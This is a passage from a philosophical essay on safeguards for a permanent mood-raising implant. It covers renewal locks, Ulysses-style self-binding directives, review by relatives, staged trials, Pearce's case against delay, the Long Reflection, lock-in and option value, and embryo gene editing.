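A permanent change can have the trial's main advantage. The manufacturer could build Joan's implant to stop after a year unless she renewed it. At the moment, it keeps working unless she acts. Requiring renewal would guard against the inertia that left the manufacturer's letter in the drawer, and perhaps against contentment too.

Requiring renewal does much less to keep a way back open for a person who is motivated to renew. On gradients, renewing is worth 20 points a year to Joan, so she would renew on time and with little thought. The woman in New York would have renewed every hour if she had needed to.

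A lapse works better if the implant won't restart until Joan has spent some time off it. Gómez-Emilsson similarly suggests, for his euphorias, wiring people so that they cannot feel hyper-motivated until they have rested enough. This kind of restriction could require a period of ordinary mood.

The random-walk model of mood suggests how long the gap should be. If the pull towards the set point is 0.1 per day, a lift of 20 points shrinks to about 18 after one day, 10 after a week and 1 after a month. If she decided on the second day, she would therefore have little experience of her old mood to judge by. Coming down from euphoria can also cause dysphoria, so the first weeks might feel worse than her old life ever did. The gap should last until her mood stops changing. If ten years of current have moved the set point, her mood will settle at a new level, and no gap will be long enough to bring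 back the old one.

Joan might also tamper with the lock. Brand's patients switched off their warning system whenever they expected a shock, and Joan would have far more to gain from tampering than they did. So a lapse that she cannot prevent has to be partly outside her control.

### Deciding in the old mood

Renewing in the unaltered state guards against loss of judgement, because a person cannot detect that loss using the judgement the current has impaired. The man with Parkinson's disease could decide about his mania only while the current was down.

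Maslen and colleagues imagine a patient with anorexia who welcomes her new appetite while the stimulator is on and asks for more treatment. When the effect wears off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. Maslen and colleagues want her to reflect on the change in both states, so that doctors can see which preferences stay stable over time. They don't think doctors should decide which state shows her true self.

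Dismissing the patient's horror as a symptom of anorexia assumes what is in dispute. Joan's old mood is no more neutral than her new one. At forty she was rather low-spirited, which might make her undervalue the implant, or life in general.

If her two answers conflict, there is still an argument for letting the unaltered Joan decide, even if she is no wiser than the altered one. Wrongly going back to her old mood is easier to correct than wrongly staying on the implant. If she goes back, she will probably miss the implant and ask for it again, but if she stays on it, she may never feel that anything is wrong. A severely depressed person might be too low to ask for anything, though, so the clinic would have to ring her.

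### Instructions written in advance

Before the operation, Joan could sign an instruction for the clinic to switch the implant off under certain conditions, even if she objects at the time. Psychiatry already uses a similar document, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which patients consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse when ill. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, both the patient and a member of the treatment team sign it, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

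Bipolar disorder is a useful comparison because mania can feel wonderful and people remember it after they recover. Gergel and Owen (2015) argue in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that someone who knows that mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may find it most rational to let people she trusts enforce treatment.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed responses from 565 people with the disorder, of whom 463 supported the directives and 65 rejected them. Of the supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking, while 40 per cent of those who rejected the directives said that their thinking was still valid when they were ill. One of them enjoyed being manic, felt happy and productive, and did not expect any psychiatrist to believe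 it.

Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Support for self-binding is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first published report of someone using such a directive. It describes Jessica (not her real name), an Englishwoman in her fifties who had lived with bipolar disorder for decades. She wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic", and listed the signs, such as spending heavily, not sleeping and inviting strangers into her life. Her doctors postponed one drafting meeting because she was depressed and could hardly imagine getting better.

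When Jessica began to relapse, she at first stood by the document. As her mania grew, she rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed. This was plausible, given the postponed meeting, but the document recorded her recovery in her own words and included a consultant's assessment that she had been fit to decide. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later, after she had recovered, she said doctors should follow what she had written when she was well. She kept the self-binding part, but asked that the police come to future assessments only if necessary.

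At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, and only two used the document. Both were psychiatrists from a team that had helped with the project. The notes of one ward round mention the document only because she brought it up.

Directives fail in similar ways in the Netherlands, where they have had legal force since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient had asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but waited a week because nobody had told the ward. Another patient's relapse progressed faster than the court, which missed its three-day deadline for approval.

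Joan's change would be slower than a relapse into mania, so courts and clinics would have time to act. But she would have trouble deciding what should trigger the instruction. She can't use sadness as a sign, but she could list behaviour, as Jessica did. She might ask the clinic to call her in if she stops answering letters of sympathy or hasn't quarrelled with anyone for two years. Jessica knew her mania well, but Joan has never lived with the implant, so she would be guessing.

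The law is a bigger obstacle. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 articles and distinguishes directives that override a patient only once she has lost the mental capacity to decide from those that also override a competent refusal. It recommends testing only the first kind. Joan may never lose capacity in the legal sense, because she can explain what the implant does, weigh the risks and give a clear answer. A directive of the recommended kind would therefore protect her if the implant made her manic, but not if it merely made her content.

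*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes Ulysses contracts as usually meant to bind people who are most likely still competent. Such a contract would cover Joan, but Jessica's case does little to justify binding a competent person, because her doctors acted when she was too ill to decide.

### People who stay as they are

Ulysses' crew could keep rowing because the wax in their ears blocked out the Sirens, but it also kept them from hearing Ulysses. Joan's sister would be more useful than the crew if she stayed unchanged and listened to Joan.

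She can guard against all three losses, because she may notice compulsion, indifference or bad judgement before Joan does. One patient whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed recalled that her sister had phoned the clinic to say things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear the sister had been right.

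She saw the problem early because she had seen it before, but the staff were free to ignore her. A right to be heard would have to require someone to respond. Members of the same research team have proposed a procedure for activating a self-binding directive, in which a trusted person and the psychiatrist apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. Joan's case would not be urgent, but her sister could have the right to demand a review that includes a month with the current off.

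The right should not amount to a veto. One survey respondent described a very controlling family and feared what a binding plan might allow. A sister might prefer the old Joan because she was easier to manage. Requiring a doctor's agreement helps a little. A Dutch psychologist described a case in which a patient's partner and the professionals had to check each other's influence on the patient's directive.

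The sister also judges from her own set point, so, like the electricity customers in California, she may mistake what she is used to for what is best. And she may die, lose patience, or have the operation herself after seeing how well Joan looks.

### Small groups first

Giving implants to a few people first protects those who come later, because any compulsion, contentment or loss of judgement would show up while most people could still refuse. It does not protect the first volunteers, so they need the other safeguards most.

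Researchers could offer the implant to 100 people and make another 100 wait. The second group would serve as a comparison, and if volunteers joined in pairs, with one partner in each group, those waiting could also report changes in their partners. But researchers who only counted complaints would learn little. Suppose 1 per cent of people would object to a good design and 2 per cent to a bad one. The chance that none of 100 independent volunteers complains is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, for a good design and 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, for a bad one. If good and bad designs were equally likely beforehand, hearing no complaints would raise the chance that the design is good from 50 per cent to only about 73 per cent.

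Checking behaviour would work better. If a bad design made 30 per cent of people stop opening their post, and a good one did so to 5 per cent, 100 volunteers would be enough to tell the two designs apart. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what to check, and they would miss any loss nobody had thought of.

They would also miss rare or slow damage. A harm that affects one person in a thousand has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 100 people. The New York woman's doctors recorded the fall in her memory score about three years after the implantation, so a six-month trial followed by a general launch would have missed it. The first volunteers would be telling their friends how well they felt, and pressure to move to the next stage would build long before the evidence was available.

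### A duty to review

Joan's promise to her sister gives her a motive that doesn't depend on how she expects to feel. A standing duty of review would make that motive formal. On a fixed date she would have to switch the implant off for a month and write down what she found, much as a company has to open its books even in a good year. This guards against contentment, because she would have to do the review even if nothing seemed wrong.

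A little evidence suggests that a prior commitment can work without force. The policy expert whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed said that having a directive was enough for some patients, because it gave them the peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. This is one person's impression, and it concerns patients whose feelings could still trouble them.

Joan might feel too little guilt to bother with the review, and on constant bliss she would feel none. Even if she is conscientious, she may let it shrink to a form that she fills in with the implant running.

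Part of the duty could fall on someone without an implant. The clinic could be required to ring Joan, and a named doctor to explain any missed review. The doctor would still have the feelings that get people to do dull but necessary things. This arrangement would fail if the clinic closed or if the manufacturer paid the doctor.

### Seven traits

Most of these safeguards surround the changed person with dates, locks and other people. Gómez-Emilsson would build some protection into the mind itself. He wants redesigned people to feel good and still earn a living, because he fears that minds indifferent to feeling would otherwise outcompete them. He lists seven traits:

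1. They always stay above hedonic zero.
2. They have a good enough picture of their physical and social surroundings.
3. They can explore the known states of consciousness at will.
4. They can produce information that is useful to others.
5. They are free from unconscious bonds and protected against mind control.
6. They can leave states that tend to hold a person in place, such as moods, loops of thought and social traps.
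7. They can make other people happier in ways those people did not know were possible.

The ability to leave fixed states guards against compulsion and would have helped the woman in New York. An accurate picture of the world and protection against mind control help preserve judgement. Nothing on the list deals with contentment, because a person may be able to leave a state and still never want to.

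The freedom to explore comes closest to keeping a way back open. The ordinary human mind is a known state of consciousness, so Link should be able to visit it. But the first trait rules out any part of the visit that falls below zero. He could experience Joan's dull Tuesday and her birthday, but not the burglary or her brother's death. He would return having seen only the pleasant half of the old life, and might reasonably wonder why anyone would want the other half.

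The conflict disappears if the first trait can be suspended during a visit that a person has chosen. Gómez-Emilsson insists on the trait mainly to protect beings that someone else designs and creates, since they never agreed to suffer. An adult who wants to see what her old mind was like can consent. Link would still need a motive to go, and a fixed date for the visit might help him more than an eighth trait.

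### Sending someone back who would rather stay

Suppose the date arrives and Joan asks the clinic not to let her implant stop. She is sane and solvent, and her friends enjoy her company. The clinic lets it stop anyway, and she spends a month in an unwanted mood to settle a question she never raised. Nobody would put a naturally cheerful woman through this to find out whether her cheerfulness was justified.

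On the invented scale, she loses at most a twelfth of 20 points, or about 1.7, during the month. If this happens once every ten years, she loses less than 1 per cent of the 200 points she gains from the implant in that time. That is a small loss for a low-spirited but healthy person, but the month could be dangerous for someone whose depression nearly killed her before the operation.

Defenders of the automatic return can answer that Joan consented. Before the operation, when she could weigh the terms, she agreed to the month, and she has had ten good years on those terms. Eight of the 50 articles in Stephenson and colleagues' review call this self-paternalism and treat it as acceptable because the person herself directs the interference. Jessica said that in following her plan she was "being my own mother".

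She also approved afterwards. An old defence of forced treatment, the "thank you" theory, holds that coercion can be justified if a patient needed treatment, lost the capacity to decide and regained it, and then approves of what happened. In Stephenson and colleagues' case report, Jessica had asked for treatment beforehand as well. But she was well both times she approved, and she never agreed while manic. The case is good evidence that her wishes when well are stable, though it can't settle whether they should outrank her wishes when manic. Most of the argument that they should rests on her having been too ill to decide.

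Joan would be competent when the clinic overruled her, so her critics can say that the earlier Joan has no authority over the later one. Fifteen of the 50 articles raise this problem. Some cite John Stuart Mill's view that a contract to become a slave is void because it gives up the freedom that makes contracts binding. Others argue that consent can expire. Joan's consent is also weaker than Jessica's because Joan, at forty, had never felt the mood she was agreeing to lose, while Jessica knew from experience what her plan would take from her.

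These are strong reasons against an instruction that would send Joan back for good. They count for less against a single month, because at the end of it Joan, at fifty, remembers both lives and decides for herself, and she can have the implant restarted the same afternoon. Her younger self has decided only that she will face that choice, although the month itself still rests on the younger Joan's consent alone.

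The clinic could rely on it less by asking Joan every year, while the implant is on, whether she still accepts the next review. She would probably find it easy to agree to something years away. If she refused, the clinic would have to choose between overruling a competent woman and letting her way back close.

It may matter how the clinic would overrule Joan. If she accepted a device knowing that it would expire unless renewed, declining to renew it is like calling in a loan. Holding her down to switch it off is closer to assault. Joan may not see much difference, since she loses her mood either way. But people who doubt that an earlier self can bind a later one could still accept a device that expires, as long as she knew the terms and nobody uses force on her.

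Even that would be too harsh for the woman whose depression nearly killed her. Regular calls from a doctor, and a sister who can demand a hearing, may be all that anyone could decently impose on her. Those safeguards might not be enough if she were content and competent but wrong to keep the change.

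## Should a civilisation put off such a change?

Every safeguard that might help Joan relies on somebody who hasn't had the operation, whether her sister, a doctor who rings to check on her, or the patients still waiting their turn. If everyone had an implant or were born cheerful, nobody would be left to do those jobs. Some philosophers think humanity should put off choices of this size until it knows much more about what is worth wanting. Pearce thinks waiting would be reckless because of everyone who would suffer in the meantime.

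### The long reflection

Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, thinks humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level. This is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. People could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire", as he writes in *The Precipice* (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). He calls this period the Long Reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending ten thousand years on the question, and leaving irreversible projects such as settling other star systems until they have finished. He compares this to spending a few minutes choosing a career, given the billions of years that may lie ahead. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

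The main argument for waiting is that thoughtful people have been badly wrong before. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, sees a clear decline in persecution over the centuries, but thinks the meat industry still inflicts injustice on billions of animals. If the Athenians had been able to use implants to make themselves and their descendants permanently content, they might have kept their slaves without guilt, and perhaps given the slaves implants too. People today probably have faults that are just as hard to see.

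A civilisation may not be able to make itself safe before it reflects on such a change. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks whether anyone could remove the existential risks without making momentous and irreversible decisions, and gives altering the human genome as one example. If governments could prevent nuclear war only by making people calmer, they would have to decide, before the reflection began, how people should feel.

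Time to think may also be the wrong remedy. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that humans need to correct flaws that more reflection alone won't fix. Pearce makes a similar point in his answer to Objection 34 in HedWeb's *Objections*, a list of challenges to his manifesto. He calls it a "bootstrap" problem, because people may not be wise enough to foresee the results of enhancing themselves until they have done it. If ordinary human moods distort judgement, ten thousand years of thinking in those moods might only make people very sure of a distorted answer.

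Pearce doesn't conclude that people should try everything at once. A strain of mice engineered to have better memories turned out to be chronically more sensitive to pain. Parents who had rushed to give their children the same gene might have produced, in his words, "pain-ridden child prodigies".

### States that people could leave but won't

Waiting is worthwhile only if some choices are hard to undo. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, examines which choices those might be. It prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The essay rejects the usual definition, a state that a society cannot escape, because it leaves out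 societies whose members could change course but never will.

Off switches do little to prevent lock-in in this sense. Even if every household in a country had a working switch, the country would be locked in as soon as an observer could confidently predict that no one would use them.

One mechanism in the essay is the power to edit one's own beliefs and preferences. Someone might choose to obey a religious teacher and also choose to go on wanting to obey, so that the second preference protects the first. Contentment may protect itself without a second preference. But the essay is mainly about the values of people with power, whereas a mood implant changes how people feel. If Pearce is right that a higher set point leaves values alone, a happy population would be locked into little besides its mood, and could go on arguing about justice and rewriting its laws.

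A temporary change can become permanent. The essay describes leaders who are secure in power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A national trial of mood implants could become permanent in the same way, even without a dictator. Voters who had enjoyed the implants for ten years would extend the licence for another twenty, and by the end of that time few doctors would remember treating patients who didn't have them.

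The essay estimates that the spread of possible values for the future, measured as a variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. This is one person's judgement, and it assumes that people now alive will see artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as humans at most kinds of thinking, and that it will speed up the rest of technology enormously. If that doesn't happen, people will have longer to notice a mistake before anyone can make it permanent.

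### What an open choice is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who could develop a piece of wild land or leave it alone. She doesn't yet know how much people will come to value the wild land, and she can't undo the development. They showed that she should be more reluctant to build than the average costs and benefits suggest, even if she doesn't mind taking risks, because building now removes her chance to act on what she learns later. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

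Suppose a new design for mood is worth +10 to a civilisation if it is good and −20 if it is bad, counting life as it is now as 0. The design has a 70 per cent chance of being good. Adopting it for good is then worth

*0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1*

which is slightly better than doing nothing. The alternatives are to wait, at a cost of 2, until researchers find out which kind it is, or to adopt it now with a way back that limits the loss to 3.

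| Plan | If the design is good (70%) | If it is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it for good | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Wait, then adopt it only if it is good | 8 | −2 | 5 |
| Adopt it with a way back that people would use | 10 | −3 | 6.1 |
| Adopt it with a way back that nobody wants | 10 | −20 | 1 |

The technology is identical in the last two rows. Even with a perfect, tested way back in every home, the plan is worth only 1 if the design has taken away people's wish to use it. If people living with a bad design would go back with probability *r*, the plan is worth 1 + 5.1*r*, so on these numbers it beats waiting only when *r* is above about 78 per cent.

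Waiting is worth 5 only if researchers find out which kind of design it is. If they would catch a bad design with probability *d*, and never mistake a good one for a bad one, waiting is worth 6*d* − 1. Waiting is then better than adopting at once only if they would catch more than a third of bad designs. A trial in which contented volunteers fill in questionnaires might not catch that many.

People who prioritise preventing suffering have objected to relying on option value. They argue that it is most useful if the future is run by careful, modest people who will change course when they see good reason to, but that kind of future was not the main worry. Similarly, the populations most likely to reverse a redesign of their feelings are those whose motives and judgement it has harmed least.

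### What delay costs

If the loss from waiting is *c* instead of 2, waiting is worth 7 − *c*, which is less than the value of immediate adoption when *c* is more than 6. The argument against waiting is that the loss is far greater than 6.

Pearce argues that delay is "morally reckless" because hundreds of millions of people and billions of animals are suffering badly now. He considers it urgent to relieve suffering but thinks refining lives that are already good can wait. People demand much stronger proof of safety for an improved aspirin than for a drug that might save someone dying of AIDS, and he thinks the same reasoning should apply to treating mental pain.

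Pearce's historical example is surgical anaesthesia. In 1846 William Morton demonstrated general anaesthesia at Massachusetts General Hospital, and within a year surgeons in Europe, Asia and Australasia were using ether and chloroform. Nobody understood how these drugs worked or knew whether they caused brain damage that would appear decades later. Pearce concedes that doctors would ideally have run long trials first, but a thirty-year delay would have meant three more decades of operations on conscious patients. He admires the physician John Snow, who adopted anaesthesia promptly but carefully, standardising the doses and monitoring his patients, and saved many lives.

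Pearce admits the comparison is inexact, because most people today are not in extreme distress. He accepts that people who are fairly satisfied, and whose dependants are too, have strong reasons to be cautious about untested mood enhancers. By that standard, Joan should have waited, but the woman whose depression nearly killed her did not need to.

The comparison also fails because anaesthesia wears off, a difference Pearce doesn't discuss. Snow's patients woke up with their ordinary feelings and could tell him what had gone wrong, which is partly how he learned to give anaesthesia safely. After a permanent change of set point, people would not return to their ordinary feelings and be able to report problems in this way. So the example strongly supports bold use of temporary treatments, including on people in desperate need, but gives weaker support to permanent changes.

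How long a civilisation should wait depends on how much value is lost in each year of delay. If the loss is 0.1 a year, waiting is worthwhile for up to sixty years. For ten thousand years of reflection to be worthwhile, the loss would have to be less than 0.0006 a year. MacAskill can reply that these figures understate the stakes, because a good or bad design might last for millions of years. If the stakes were a thousand times larger, so that the design was worth +10,000 or −20,000, waiting would be worthwhile until the total loss passed 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the people who would bear the loss are mostly not the people who would benefit. Someone in unbearable pain today, for example, gains nothing from a well-considered choice made ten thousand years later.

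A compromise would avoid most of these problems. Doctors could treat severe suffering now, with the best methods available, while governments held back changes to people who are well and changes that nobody can reverse. Pearce's distinction between urgent relief and luxury supports something close to this. He would object that it makes comfortable people complacent, and that they tend to underrate pain they don't feel. He is probably right, so a civilisation that chose to wait would need to keep an honest yearly count of the suffering that continued during the delay.

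### Stuck somewhere better

In Objection 23 on HedWeb, Pearce considers the risk of lock-in, in which humanity gets stuck in a state that is better than the present but still far worse than it could have been. He says nobody should dismiss this lightly, and he gives three replies.

His first reply is that natural selection has produced so many dreadful states of mind that even a severely flawed result would be far better than what we have. In the example, the bad outcome would then be positive, say +2, instead of −20. Adopting the design permanently would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and nobody could end up worse off than today.

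Even then, waiting may be slightly better. If people who waited could replace a mediocre design with a good one, they would get 10 minus what they lose by waiting, or 8 if that loss is still 2. The reply does weaken the case for waiting, because waiting is now the worse choice once the loss exceeds 2.4, rather than 6. The reply also assumes that no outcome is worse than the present. A gentle design that wore away people's judgement over several generations could be worse, and the people living under it would probably not report it.

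The second reply is that societies can get stuck without genetic engineering, since reformers who rely on politics and economics may also settle into a poor arrangement. Pearce suggests that psychoactive drugs might even help, and compares them to simulated annealing, a method computer scientists use to search for the best solution to a problem. A simple search accepts only improvements, so it stops at the first solution that is better than its neighbours. Annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, so it can go on to find a better one further away. Pearce admits that drugs such as LSD can deliver too violent a jolt to be useful very often.

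The analogy is good, and it shows a gap in his proposal. An annealing program makes bad moves because its programmer designed it to. A contented population would have to choose the jolt and feel worse for a while, despite having no complaint about how things are. People might do so out of curiosity, or the jolt might happen by accident.

In his third reply, Pearce says people confuse his plan with soma or with rats pressing a lever. He wants to strengthen the brain's dopamine system, which should make people more motivated and more kinds of activity rewarding. Drugs that block dopamine reduce motivation and the search for novelty. So under his plan our descendants should be less likely than we are to get into a rut, though he says the danger would be "certainly not eliminated".

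This is a fair answer to anyone who expects bliss to make people idle, but it only concerns ruts within a life. A population could take up new sciences, sports and religions every decade without ever seeking a mood below hedonic zero, which is the only kind of novelty that matters here. Raising dopamine might also increase wanting more than liking, as it does in rats.

Pearce ends his answer by saying that getting stuck in paradise is "precisely what some of us are after". Anyone who shares that aim will think a way back is worth keeping only until it is clear that they have reached paradise.

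### Whether it would last

A change that nobody wants to reverse might still end if the people who have it leave fewer descendants or lose out economically. Gómez-Emilsson calls life in a single unvarying euphoria an evolutionary dead-end, unless someone engineers around its problems. He most fears "pure replicators", intelligent beings who don't care how they or anyone else feels and put all their effort into surviving and multiplying. He suggests that a colleague who takes the stimulant modafinil to maximise his income may already be turning into one.

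According to Gómez-Emilsson, a strategy that lasts must do well against other strong strategies, do well against itself, and resist rivals designed to beat it. A population of trusting cooperators easily passes the second test, and may flourish for a long time until a few cheats appear and multiply.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 99 per cent of people live in constant bliss and have 1.5 children per couple, while the other 1 per cent are unaltered and have 2. If children take after their parents and the groups don't mix, the ratio of blissful to unaltered people falls by a quarter each generation. The two groups are the same size after sixteen generations, or roughly four hundred years. If the 99 per cent instead live on gradients of wellbeing and have 1.95 children per couple, reaching equal size takes about 180 generations, or 4,500 years.

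Pearce thinks selection would favour raised set points. In his answer to Objection 26 on HedWeb, he accepts that selection will continue for as long as people age and die, but expects it to stop being blind because parents will choose their children's genes deliberately. Objection 30 is that pushy parents will choose success over happiness. He replies that the two go together, because anxious and depressed children compete badly. Low mood may have suited low-status members of a tribe, who were safer if they submitted, but ambitious parents do not want their children to have low status. He adds that cheerful, affectionate children are more rewarding to bring up.

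This argument supports gradients of bliss but not constant bliss, since a child who feels perfect whatever happens has little reason to compete. It also implies that parents might select the wrong kind of happiness. Pearce himself expects some to prefer a driven, self-regarding exuberance to serenity or empathy.

So selection could end constant bliss even if no one wanted it to. It would do this slowly, by replacing the happy people instead of changing their minds. Whatever multiplied fastest would take their place, and the result might be worse than life before the change. Selection would give little protection against gradients, which are much more likely to last. A civilisation that feared lock-in would therefore have to think hardest about gradients, the most attractive of the three designs.

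Gómez-Emilsson also has a reason for hurrying. He hopes that redesigned people could earn a living by discovering new pleasant states of mind and selling the knowledge, which would require customers who care how they feel. He thinks pure replicators will win if competition removes those customers first. A long reflection assumes that somebody can restrain this competition for thousands of years, and neither Ord's plan nor Gómez-Emilsson's explains how.

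### People who never had another mood

Joan can remember being forty, but a daughter whose parents had edited her genes before birth would have no earlier mood to remember and no earlier self whose doubts might count against her present opinion. An unedited mood would be new to her, and judging by her own life, it would be worse.

She also never agreed to the change, but no one agrees to the genes they are born with. Pearce points out that parents who decline to edit their children's genes are also making a choice, since they pass on the biology of suffering. A child who inherits a tendency to severe depression has as much reason to complain as one who inherits a cheerful temperament, and probably more.

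The stronger objection is that people would become less varied if nearly all parents chose similar settings. Today, people born gloomy and people born cheerful can meet and learn from each other. Forethought's essay raises a related possibility about morals. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones take their place, and moral progress may work the same way. If so, parents who could choose their children's preferences might end it by accident.

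People who go on having children in the ordinary way would preserve the old range of moods. Pearce treats them as an obstacle and agrees, in his answer to Objection 31 on HedWeb, that suffering will persist for as long as they do. They would be especially valuable to anyone who wants to keep a way back open, because they could describe the old life from experience. Pearce doesn't expect them to last, because he predicts that once medicine has cured ageing, the planet will fill up and societies will have to control all reproduction. He suggests that drugs or gene therapy could then reduce the longing for children, which would remove another discontent that might have led people to object. He also stresses freedom of choice, but on HedWeb (2026) he predicts that calling the end of suffering optional will one day sound as odd as "optional migraines".

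Gene editing is a long way from this, though it is advancing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2021 researchers in San Diego reported that they had made the pain gene SCN9A less active in mice without cutting the DNA, which left the animals less sensitive to pain for months. The experiment that copied part of Jo Cameron's genetic make-up in human cells followed in 2023. Pearce quotes a *Nature* news report of 5 June 2026 on the first precise editing of human embryos, by a method called base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. According to the report, the method is far from ready for the clinic and critics worry about a rush to sell it.

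None of these experiments altered anyone's mood. Pearce's list of target genes includes SLC6A4, which makes the protein that SSRIs block, and OPRM1, which makes an opioid receptor. He concedes that the obstacles are huge, because each trait depends on many genes and each gene affects many traits. SCN9A, for example, affects both pain and smell. He once expected that designing the right combinations would take centuries. He now wonders whether AI could help do it within decades, but he fears that the politics will be harder than the science.

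While nobody can edit mood safely, a civilisation loses nothing by waiting, and researchers can use the time to study people like Cameron and find out what a bad design would look like. Waiting becomes difficult once the first clinic offers mood editing. Pearce expects the first parents to choose modest wellbeing for their children, much as most parents today would like a clever child but not a genius. He also expects their idea of a normal mood to rise as they get used to it. Each couple's choice would be small, kind and sensible, and a government that wanted to wait would have to forbid it to all of them, including couples with a long family history of depression.
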